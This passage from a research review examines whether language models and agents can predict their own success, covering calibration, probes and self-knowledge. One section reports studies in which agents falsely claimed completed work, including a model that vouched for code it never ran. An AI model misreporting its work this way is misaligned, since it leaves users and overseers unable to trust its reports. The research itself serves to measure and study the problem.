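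### Useful rankings, poor probabilities

Matsnev had agents state their confidence with every action on three benchmarks: shopping on a simulated website (WebShop), household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), and errands on copies of real websites (REAL). For GPT-5.1, confidence at the last step exceeded the success rate on every benchmark and with every prompt, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66. Matsnev concludes that the estimates are useful for ranking runs but need recalibration before they can be read as probabilities.

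Part of the gap may arise because Matsnev defines the estimate as the agent's confidence that its chosen action moves the task forward, but scores it against the success of the whole run. An agent could be right about each step and still look overconfident, for the reason shown in the 50-step example.

The ranking also depends a lot on the length of the run. One way to score a run is to multiply its step-by-step estimates together. Every extra step then lowers the score, and failed runs tend to be longer. To test the effect of length, Matsnev replaced GPT-5.1's estimates with random numbers, and then with one divided by the number of steps. The ranges below are AUROCs over three versions of the prompt.

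| | Stated confidence | Random numbers | 1 / number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.90–0.96 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.96–0.99 |
| WebShop | 0.78–0.88 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.74–0.84 |
| REAL | 0.46–0.66 | 0.40–0.54 | 0.38–0.53 |

(The paper's formula also takes a root of the product, which would remove most of the effect of length, but its calibration errors and Brier scores for the random numbers fit a plain product.)

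On ALFWorld, step count ranked the runs better than the agent's confidence did, but on WebShop, confidence ranked them better by 2 to 5 points.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* reports a similar result for a small Qwen model. Predictions based only on how far a run had gone and how much the model had written had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86 on three benchmarks, while the untrained model's stated confidence was close to guessing. The paper therefore recommends comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task and step, which removes the effects of difficulty and length. Neither of the two coding studies made this comparison, so even their modest AUROCs may come from judging task difficulty.

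Asking an agent for estimates at every step may lower its success rate. Matsnev found that average success fell from 28.6% with the simplest confidence prompt to 27.0% with the most elaborate. He attributes this to reasoning that went into the estimates instead of the task. The overall drop is small enough to be chance, but success on REAL fell from 32.1% to 19.2%.

### Calibrators that read the whole trajectory

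Instead of asking the model for a number, researchers can train a separate program to estimate success from the full record of a run. Zhang and colleagues, at the software company Salesforce, start from the probability the model gave to each word or part of a word it wrote. From these they compute 48 features of four kinds:

- how confidence changes from step to step
- how much it varies within a step
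- what it is at the first and last steps
- how long the run is, in steps and in words.

A logistic model then gives each feature a weight and turns the total into an estimate between 0 and 1:

> confidence = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of features, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. One version keeps all 48 features, and another drops those that contribute little. The model is this simple because labeled runs are expensive. When trained on 100 to 400 runs, it had lower and steadier errors than neural networks that take the raw probabilities as input.

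They tested it on eight benchmarks, mostly of hard questions that agents could use tools to answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the answers were right, and agreed with human experts 90 to 95% of the time. On simple factual questions (SimpleQA), the reduced calibrator had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for the agents' stated confidence. On graduate-level science questions (GPQA), the AUROCs were 0.71 and 0.59.

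On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, calibration error fell from 0.66 to 0.03 and the Brier score from 0.53 to 0.09, but AUROC only rose from 0.61 to 0.64. The first two results make the calibrator look better than it is. It had mainly learned to give low estimates, which is enough for a low Brier score because agents usually fail this exam.

No single feature worked in every setting. Confidence at the start or end of a run was most often the strongest signal, especially on the science questions, where low confidence at the last step after long reasoning was a sign of failure. On the simple questions, the useful signals came from throughout the run.

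A calibrator would be most useful for new kinds of work that have no labeled runs. The table compares reduced calibrators trained on other benchmarks with ones trained on the target benchmark.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | AUROC if trained on target | ECE | ECE if trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
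| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Seven benchmarks | GAIA (tasks for a general assistant) | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The estimates transferred between similar kinds of questions with no loss. From MMLU-Pro to Humanity's Last Exam, their ranking was fully preserved, but they no longer matched the actual success rate, probably because agents fail the exam much more often. The heads that Kadavath and colleagues trained were also poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks.

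Zhang and colleagues present the GAIA result as a step towards a universal calibrator, because the calibrator had a lower calibration error than one trained on GAIA. But its Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

The method also needs word probabilities, which aren't available for many commercial models. If a user has access to the model's internals, its activations may be a better source of estimates. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, recorded a model's activations at the end of each action except the final "submit", averaged them over the run, and trained a logistic probe on the averages. They tested three small open coding models on short tasks in a Linux shell, a database and Python, and used programs to check the results.

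The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and it beat the 48-feature method in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. In the ninth, a second method that tracked how the activations changed from step to step did best. The models are old and have at most 14 billion parameters, and the runs lasted at most ten turns, so the probe's advantage may not carry over to long runs by current agents. The probe may also be partly detecting task difficulty.

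### Claims of completed work

When agents stop, they normally report that the work is done rather than state a probability of success. Such a report is a forecast with only two possible values, and researchers can score it if they can check the outcome without relying on the agent's report.

Developers have begun to audit these claims. According to Tosato, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards (published reports on model testing) for the Claude 5 models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviors in coding, and the independent evaluator METR also reports that models overclaim. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how often models do this.

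Those rates measure two different things, the share of failed runs that end in a claim of success and the share of success claims that are false. If an agent claims success on every run, the first share is 100%, the second equals its failure rate, and its claims give no information about which runs worked.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured how often agents claim success when they have failed. On AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps, the researchers judged success from the final state of the apps' databases. Agents that explicitly signal completion did so in 75.8% of their failed runs. Reasoning did not prevent false claims. On a second benchmark, tau2-bench, Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false success, 79%, and its reasoning tended to justify claiming completion instead of checking whether the task was done. In *RUIBench*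 (2026), where coding agents operate robots, Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed runs, and Codex did so in 70.9%.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make tasks harder for agents. In one case the site showed a false confirmation that it had accepted a product return, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declared the task finished without checking the order. Four of the six agents that worked from a page's text declared completion in 99 to 100% of the altered runs, and 54 to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those declared complete had failed, so declaring completion less often did not make their claims more reliable. These rates come from deliberately difficult conditions and will be lower in ordinary use.

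An agent's instructions also affect how often it claims success after a tool fails. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) made a tool fail and found that six models claimed success to the user in 22.8% of responses overall. In the first three models tested, the rate was 85.0% when the prompt forced a choice between fixed answers and near zero with a neutral prompt.

#### Evidence the agent already had

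An agent may claim success because it has no sign of the failure, or despite having one. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 rejected submissions by coding agents. In at least 43 of them (14.3%), the agent's own test output named a test that the submission later failed in grading, and the last mention of that test still showed it failing.

In *RUIBench*, the evidence was more often visible to the agent. A fresh judge that saw only the final camera images, which the agent had already received, recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The separate reviewers of code had weak results, but a fault in a patch may appear only when someone runs it, whereas a dropped object is visible in a picture. The percentages cover only false claims, so a judge that rejected every claim would score 100%.

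Agents that can run code often write their own tests, but passing these tests was weak evidence of success in *FeatureArc* (2026). Agents built software in stages, and hidden tests decided whether each stage worked. Agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Of these, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the agents' own tests have an AUROC of about 0.53. They were especially misleading after an earlier failure, when 75.5% of the stages that passed the agent's tests failed the hidden ones, compared with 28.7% after a success. An agent that misunderstands the specification will probably write tests with the same misunderstanding.

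Using another language model for the check is also risky. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that model judges tend to treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion, and false claims of completion come with such messages.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report that correctly says a task is complete can still misdescribe what the agent saw or made.

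Agents' admissions of failure are more trustworthy than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built or improved other agents, and the researchers compared their final reports with the record of what they had done. They called a report unsupported only if the record contradicted it, so a later test failure alone did not count. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, including one in which GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program whose final version it had never run. Another 21 reports admitted that the work was incomplete or had failed, and the record contradicted none of them.

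## Knowledge of one's own ability, or of how hard a question is for any model

Language models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so a model could predict its own results fairly well by estimating how hard a question is for language models in general.

Suppose Models X and Y each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 50 and both wrong on 30, and each is right on 10 that the other gets wrong. A forecaster who knew nothing about Model X could predict that it would succeed where Y succeeded and fail where Y failed. These forecasts would be right for 80 of the 100 questions, with an AUROC of 0.79. But they would be wrong for all 20 questions on which the models differ, which are the only ones where the choice of model matters.

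A good AUROC on an ordinary test set is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge. Researchers have to compare a model's forecast with forecasts from other models, or test it on questions where models differ, to find out whether it contains anything specific to that model.

### Two models trained on different text

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same design but different training text. Model 1 was trained on four passes through a high-quality collection, and Model 2 on one pass through the same collection mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers used each model's own record on trivia questions to train it to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer. They then looked at 650 test questions that only Model 1 answered correctly and 826 that only Model 2 did.

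| | Questions only Model 1 gets right | Questions only Model 2 gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Model 2's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave higher estimates to the questions it could answer itself. If both had learned only a shared difficulty estimate, they would have given higher estimates to the same questions, so the estimates contained some model-specific information. The differences were small, at 5.5 points for Model 1 and 6.8 for Model 2. Both models' average estimates were below 50% even on questions they answered correctly.

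The researchers also crossed the training. They started from each model and trained it on each model's record, which gave four forecasters with these AUROCs:

| Forecaster built from | Predicting Model 1 | Predicting Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Model 2 | 0.863 | 0.872 |

One number can summarize such a table. If X→Y is the AUROC of a forecaster built from model X when it predicts model Y's results, then:

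> own-model advantage = ½ · [(X→X − Y→X) + (Y→Y − X→Y)]

A forecaster that is good at predicting all models raises one positive and one negative term equally, and so does a model whose results are easy to predict. Both effects cancel, leaving the benefit a model gets from predicting its own results. Here that benefit is 0.013, and nearly all of it comes from Model 2.

### Models that predict each other

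Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the crossed training with larger and newer models. They graded the answers of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They then trained each model to predict whether its own answers and the other model's were correct, using about 10,000 examples for training and 3,500 for testing. The predicting model saw only the question in one version and both the question and the answer in the other.

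| Forecaster | Qwen's results, question only | Llama's results, question only | Qwen's results, answer shown | Llama's results, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

When the answers were visible, Qwen predicted Llama's results much better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to knowledge of the subject matter. Qwen scores higher on MMLU (83.5% against 78.3%), so it can more often tell that an answer is wrong, whichever model gave it. The own-model advantage is about −0.02, meaning a model did slightly worse when it judged itself.

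Hiding the answer removes most of the benefit of knowing the subject. The two models then predicted Llama's results about equally well, while Qwen still predicted its own results better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness. The own-model advantage in this version is about 0.01, close to the figure from 2022, and the same calculation gives 0.009 and 0.005 for two pairs of smaller models. With 3,500 test questions, differences this small could be chance or a real effect too small to be useful.

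Training might overwrite any information a model has about itself, so Xiao and colleagues also had five untrained models predict their own and one another's results. Qwen3-8B was the best at predicting each model's results. Gemma3-4B was worse at predicting its own results than those of any other model.

The researchers then trained a single copy of Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, including its own. It predicted Qwen3-8B's results with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's record. The first copy had eight times as many training examples, so the comparison isn't quite even, but it does show that other models' results help predict a model's own. In another test, the forecaster was given the question, the chosen option and the name of the model that chose it. Removing the name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, so most of what the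 forecaster had learned applied to any model.

### Questions on which the models disagree

A test on all questions can miss private knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three open models of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems. Suppose Gemma's activations contain a private signal that Gemma will succeed. A probe on those activations could use the signal to predict Llama's success too, because the two models so often succeed together. It might then match a probe on Llama's own activations, even if Llama also had a private signal.

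Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained their probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. They avoided training only on these disagreements because Llama is right on them exactly when Gemma is wrong. A probe on Gemma could then seem to detect information about Llama when it had only learned to reverse Gemma's signal about its own correctness.

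On the full test sets, probes on a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over probes on another model's. On the disagreements, the own-model probes were better for all three models on all three factual datasets. On math problems they had no advantage, and on one set of word problems the outside probes usually did better. (That set has only 142 to 216 disagreements per pair of models, compared with about 1,600 to 2,300 for the trivia questions.)

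This is some of the best evidence that models hold information about their own success that other models lack, but the effect is small. In a version of the test that also allowed probes on the larger Qwen3-32B, the own-model probes' advantage in AUROC on two of the factual datasets was 0.015 to 0.034 averaged over layers, and 0.03 to 0.08 at the best layer. At the best layer, their AUROC on these questions was still only about 0.53 to 0.59 in the published figures, where guessing gives 0.5. On the third factual dataset, the advantage was no longer statistically significant for Qwen2.5.

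The test also favors own-model probes in one respect. If a probe on Gemma that predicts Llama's success has learned to use Gemma's private signal, that signal misleads it on every question where Gemma and Llama disagree. The probe on Llama could then do better even if Llama has no private signal of its own. An advantage for the own-model probe therefore shows that at least one of the two models has private information, but not necessarily the one whose success the probe predicts.

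A plausible explanation for the difference between facts and math is that whether a model knows a fact depends on what it happened to retain from its training text, while the difficulty of a math problem depends more on the problem's structure, which any model can read. The results by layer fit this explanation. The factual advantage was near zero in the early layers and became reliable about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, where earlier research locates the recall of facts.

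Ashuach and colleagues also gave the models only the names and nouns from each question. On the factual datasets, probes on these words kept 54 to 75% of their above-chance performance, so familiarity with the subject probably accounts for much of the signal. On the word problems, the probes did no better than guessing.

### Twenty models and a common scale

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, studied what models state instead of what their activations contain. They asked 20 models a yes-or-no question about each task: could they do it correctly without extra help, such as a reference passage or a worked solution? The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks came from six benchmarks, with 421 to 1,000 tasks from each:

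- SQuAD, factual questions whose source passages the researchers had removed
- MMLU-Pro, academic questions without their answer options
- LegalBench, questions about clauses in contracts
- MATH and Omni-MATH, competition problems
- SciCode, scientific programming.

Moran and Whiting wanted to know whether the models' answers reflected 20 separate judgments or one shared judgment. Ordinary correlation is misleading here because some models answer yes much more often than others. For example, if two models rank 100 questions in exactly the same order of difficulty, but one answers yes to the easiest 80 and the other to only the easiest 20, they give different answers to 60 questions and the correlation between their answers is only 0.25.

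Tetrachoric correlation corrects for this. It assumes that each model has a hidden confidence score for every question, that the scores are normally distributed, and that the model answers yes when the score passes its own threshold. Each threshold is calculated from how often the model answers yes. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between the two models' hidden scores that would produce the observed share of questions to which both answer yes. In the example it is 1, because the bold model answers yes to every question that the cautious model does.

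The next step is a factor analysis of the correlations between all pairs of models. It finds the scale, or factor, that explains the most variation in the hidden scores, then a second that explains the most of what remains, and so on. If all the models used the same scale of difficulty and differed only in their thresholds, the first factor would explain nearly all the variation. If their judgments were unrelated, each of the 20 factors would explain about 5%, apart from noise.

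A shared scale is consistent with self-knowledge, because the models' actual results are also similar. On SQuAD, one factor accounts for about 68% of the variation in which questions the models get right. Moran and Whiting therefore checked whether the main factor in confidence matched the main factor in performance, first on all questions and then on contested ones, where between 10% and 90% of the models answered yes and between 10% and 90% were right.

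| | First factor in confidence | Second factor in confidence | Correlation with performance, all questions | Correlation with performance, contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 55% | 29% | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 17% | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| LegalBench | 36% | 31% | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| SciCode | 37% | 18% | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Omni-MATH | 36% | 21% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| MATH | 25% | 12% | 0.21 | 0.00 |

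On SQuAD and MMLU-Pro, one factor dominates. Moran and Whiting argue that the second factor is partly an artifact, because models that almost always give the same answer make the correlations noisy. This argument is less convincing for LegalBench, where the second factor is nearly as large as the first. Moran and Whiting treat the results for math and programming as exploratory because the method assumes normally distributed data, and these data are not.

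The confidence factor matches performance mainly on questions that nearly every model gets right or nearly every model gets wrong. Its correlations with performance are lower on questions where models differ. Some of that drop is expected, because removing the easiest and hardest questions lowers almost any correlation of this kind. But the remaining correlations are so low that the models' shared judgment is a poor guide even to how hard these questions are for models in general.

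### Pairwise calibration

Moran and Whiting then tested self-knowledge more directly. When one model is more confident than another about a question, is it also more likely to be right? Pairwise calibration measures this for two models at a time. Each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, and each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. For every question, we subtract Model Y's values from Model X's. An invented example with four questions shows how this works:

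| Question | X's forecast | Y's forecast | X's result | Y's result | Confidence difference | Performance difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | right | wrong | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | no | yes | wrong | right | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | yes | yes | right | right | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | no | wrong | right | +1 | −1 |

The measure, Kendall's τ-b, compares every pair of questions. A pair is concordant if the question with the higher confidence difference also has the higher performance difference, and discordant if it has the lower one:

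> τ-b = (C − D) / √[(n − n_c)(n − n_p)]

C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, and n is the number of all pairs. n_c is the number of pairs with equal confidence differences, and n_p is the number with equal performance differences. The four questions form six pairs. Three are concordant, one (questions 3 and 4) is discordant, one ties on confidence and one ties on performance. So τ-b is (3 − 1) / √(5 · 5), or 0.4. A value of 1 would mean that differences in confidence always match differences in performance, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

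Questions on which both models make the same forecast have a confidence difference of 0, so a difficulty judgment that both models share largely drops out. The covariance of the two differences, which has the same sign as τ-b in simple cases like this one, shows why:

> cov(c_X − c_Y, p_X − p_Y) = [cov(c_X, p_X) − cov(c_Y, p_X)] + [cov(c_Y, p_Y) − cov(c_X, p_Y)]

Here c is a model's confidence and p is its performance. The right-hand side has the same form as the own-model advantage in the crossed training. It is positive only if, on balance, the models' forecasts fit their own results better than each other's.

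The average τ-b over all pairs of models was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH, which is tiny but higher than chance would produce. For comparison, Moran and Whiting kept each model's forecasts attached to its results but shuffled the questions separately for each model, which removed any shared difficulty. On every benchmark except MATH, pairwise calibration was clearly higher after the shuffling. One model's forecasts must therefore have predicted another model's results nearly as well as its own.

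#### Differences in overall ability

Even the small positive values needn't come from knowledge of particular questions. Suppose again that one model predicts success on the easiest 80 of 100 questions and another on the easiest 20, and that each solves exactly the questions it predicted it would. On the 60 questions in between, the first model predicts success and succeeds, while the second predicts failure and fails, so τ-b is 1. Yet a model could make these predictions from the common scale of difficulty and a rough estimate of its overall ability.

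To remove this effect, Moran and Whiting looked only at pairs of models with similar accuracy. As they narrowed the permitted gap in accuracy, average pairwise calibration fell to zero on every benchmark except MATH. A model's knowledge of its overall accuracy would still be a kind of self-knowledge, but the models weren't reliable about that either, since those that predicted success more often weren't consistently more accurate.

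#### The exception in mathematics

On MATH, pairwise calibration persisted among models of equal accuracy, but the effect was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, with a median τ-b of 0.129. Pairs of the same type showed no significant effect. Moran and Whiting read the replies and found that reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could solve it, so the effect may not reflect self-knowledge.

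They identified such replies with a simple program that looked for at least three of five signs, including mathematical notation, numbered steps and a length of more than 120 words. They had no labeled examples to test the program against, but they checked a sample by hand. Moran and Whiting don't count these forecasts as self-knowledge, which they define as judging an ability without using it.

#### How much there is to find

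Models' abilities differ enough that private information could still make a large difference to their predictions. In the example at the start of this section, Models X and Y agree on 80% of the questions, and using one model's results to predict the other's gives an AUROC of 0.79, while perfect self-knowledge would give 1. If the models' abilities were nearly identical, these tests would have been bound to fail because there would be little individual knowledge to detect.

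Luck is a more serious limit. Two models may disagree on a question because both are close to the edge of what they know, so that a small change in wording would reverse either result. No forecaster could then reliably predict which model will be right. Moran and Whiting graded one answer per question, as did Ashuach and colleagues, so neither study can separate this kind of luck from a failure of self-knowledge. Varying the wording of the questions on which the models disagreed, and having each model answer many times, would show how predictable the results were.

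### What a single yes or no leaves out

Moran and Whiting asked each model once, at temperature 0, so that it gave its most probable reply. A model that is 55% sure and one that is 95% sure would both say yes, and the pairwise test would treat them as equally confident. The researchers acknowledge that this hides some of the variation.

They partly addressed it by choosing a typical model for each benchmark, asking it the same question 20 times at a higher temperature, and using the share of yes replies as its estimate. They compared the AUROC of this estimate with that of three alternatives. One was the average of all the models' single replies. The other two were simple classifiers. The first used features of the question's wording, and the second used those plus features of the reasoning the model wrote before its yes or no.

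| | Model's own 20 replies | All models' replies | Question wording | Wording and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| LegalBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
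| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

In six of the seven rows, all the models' combined replies predicted a model's success better than its own replies did. This doesn't prove that a model's own replies contain no extra information about its ability, because averaging over 20 models cancels out their individual errors, while asking one model 20 times repeats its errors. A better test would be whether adding a model's own replies to the average of the others improves the prediction.

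The last column supports the objection that a yes or no loses information. In four rows, the classifier that read the model's reasoning did better than the model's replies. The classifier had the advantage of training on graded answers, but it used only crude features, such as the length of the reasoning and how often it contained words like "maybe". Longer reasoning was a sign of failure, but a model may write more about questions that all models find hard. Nobody has tested whether the lost information is specific to the model.

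The coarseness of yes-or-no answers is probably not the main reason the pairwise signal was so weak. Xiao and colleagues trained forecasters that gave probabilities instead, and the advantage from predicting themselves was still only about 0.01 in AUROC.

### Acting on confidence

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, reached a more positive conclusion by testing models' choices instead of asking them for estimates. His method comes from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a test they expect to fail. In his Delegate Game, a model tries to get as many right answers as possible for its team by either answering a question or passing it to a teammate. The model has already seen examples of how well the teammate does. A model that can predict its own errors should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

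A model could also succeed by passing on questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, length, unusual characters and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. For some models he also controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. With these controls, many models still tended to answer, rather than pass on, the questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test. The relationship was weak, with partial correlations of at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions, and few models showed it on every set.

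Correctness is a noisy measure of what a model could detect about itself, because a model may be confident and wrong. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the answer probabilities in the earlier test, which is high when the probability is spread across several options. Entropy predicted the decision to delegate better than correctness did, with partial correlations of up to nearly 0.5. Models thus act to some extent on a signal of their own uncertainty that isn't visible in the question.

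These results conflict less with Moran and Whiting's than they seem to, because Ackerman controls for difficulty that people can see or rate, while Moran and Whiting compare models with one another. If a question makes most language models uncertain for reasons that people wouldn't notice, a model that delegates it would pass Ackerman's test but contribute nothing to pairwise calibration. Controlling for other models' uncertainty in the Delegate Game would show how much of the effect is specific to the model being tested.

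### Private information about belief

A model's stated confidence may also leave out information in its activations. Probes did better than stated percentages in the experiments by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, and the small advantage on factual questions that Ashuach and colleagues found also came from activations. But a probe may detect the model's assessment of its answer instead of whether the answer is correct.

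A model's judgment of an answer usually matches whether the answer is correct, so Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for cases where the two conflict, such as a wrong answer that the model confidently endorses. In these cases, ordinary correctness probes often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. In all four models tested, a direction in the activations associated with the model's own judgment carried over between math and factual recall, while a direction associated with actual correctness did not. Lu's probes read activations for answers already in the model's context, so the result may not apply to forecasts made from the question alone.

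Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, found something similar before the answer. They trained ten open models to estimate, from a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. They then compared the estimates with this probability, which they call accuracy, and with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's choices are:

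> consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives to the M options. If a model gives one of four options 97% and each of the others 1%, its consistency is 0.88, whether the favored option is right (accuracy 97%) or wrong (accuracy 1%).

Qwen3.5-9B's estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on new kinds of arithmetic problems, which closely resembled the training problems. On medical topics absent from its training, the estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy but 0.94 with consistency, and they were far too high on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On unfamiliar questions, the model had learned to predict how consistently it would answer, which is information about itself but not about whether it is right. Other models may be equally consistent on the same questions, so this information need not be private.

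### Predictions of other behavior

Researchers have run the same kind of test on behavior other than success, such as whether a model would change its answer under pressure. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used the crossed design, training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each on data about itself and on data about the other. Each model predicted its own behavior only as well as the other model did, so the paper found no evidence of privileged access, meaning information about a model's internal state that outside observers lack.

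*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) showed models the test items from nine evaluations and asked them to predict how they would behave. The predictions correlated with the models' actual behavior at 0.24. When it asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. Other models' descriptions of themselves predicted a model's behavior at least as well as its own description did.

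Other results suggest that models do have some self-knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues cite experiments by Binder and colleagues in which models trained on their own behavior predicted it better than other models did, although mostly in simple settings. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found an advantage for self-prediction on one task with the pair Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Elsewhere it found no consistent advantage, and the stronger Qwen model could predict Llama's behavior better than Llama itself did.

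The clearest positive result comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which measured how much a model's explanation of an answer helps to predict its behavior. The researchers then replaced the explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. For every family, the model's own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. Reasoning models may have an advantage because they can draw on written reasoning that the other model can't see, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, also showed the advantage.

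## Whether more capable models predict themselves better

Even if a model's estimates mostly reflect how hard a question is for any model, a more capable model might judge that difficulty better. Claims (b), (c) and (d) all imply that better performance comes with better self-prediction, whether we compare tasks, models or model sizes.

### Across tasks

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues plotted calibration error against accuracy for every task in BIG-Bench, the older collection of tests. They rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as 0, because a question with two options is easier to guess than one with five. They found no noticeable correlation between calibration error and accuracy, although larger models usually improved on both. This is possible because a model can be well calibrated on tasks it mostly fails, as Model W was when it predicted it would solve 2% of its tasks and solved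 2%.

That result comes from the probabilities that models without chat training gave to lettered options. In contrast, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study, found that current models that state their confidence are overconfident on average, as people are. They were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

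A small medical test in Nazzal (2026), *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, shows how this comes about. GPT-4.1 nano read invented patient descriptions and decided between Alzheimer-type decline and depression. The descriptions with a definite answer came in 12 kinds that differed in how strong, complete and consistent the evidence was. Accuracy ranged from 44% to 100% across these kinds, but average confidence ranged only from 69% to 85%. The model was underconfident by 15 to 29 points on the kinds where it got every answer right, and overconfident by 28 points on moderate Alzheimer's cases with conflicting evidence. Each kind had only nine trials, so the individual figures are rough.

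When confidence varies this little, calibration is best on tasks where accuracy is close to the model's usual confidence, and worse on both harder and easier tasks. So claim (b) does not hold for calibration on easy tasks, even though the model is most competent at them.

For discrimination, Cacioli offers a partial test. He measured how much a model's confidence reveals about whether its answers to trivia questions are correct. Confidence revealed least on science and technology for all four models, and most on pop culture for three of them. On this measure, Gemma 2 scored more than three times as high on pop culture as on science. How well a model predicts its own success can therefore vary a lot between subjects, but this supports (b) only if the models also know less about science than about pop culture.

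### Four models and a faulty grader

The same study is relevant to claim (c) because its earlier versions reported that the more accurate a model was, the less its confidence revealed about whether its answers were correct. Cacioli gave four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set based on real web searches. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. He measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words in the answer, and used normalised information to score how much it revealed.

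The table shows the TriviaQA results at a temperature of 1, before and after he corrected the grading.

| | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Information, before | Information, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

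Before the grading was corrected, the models' ranking by accuracy was the exact reverse of their ranking by how informative their confidence was, a rank correlation of −1. Mistral had the lowest accuracy and the most informative confidence. It also wrote the longest answers, so it lost the most accuracy to the original grader's mistakes on long answers. Better grading raised Mistral's accuracy by 13 points, and its confidence was no longer the most informative. Its confidence probably scored well earlier because long answers have different average word probabilities from short ones, so confidence partly predicted the grader's mistakes.

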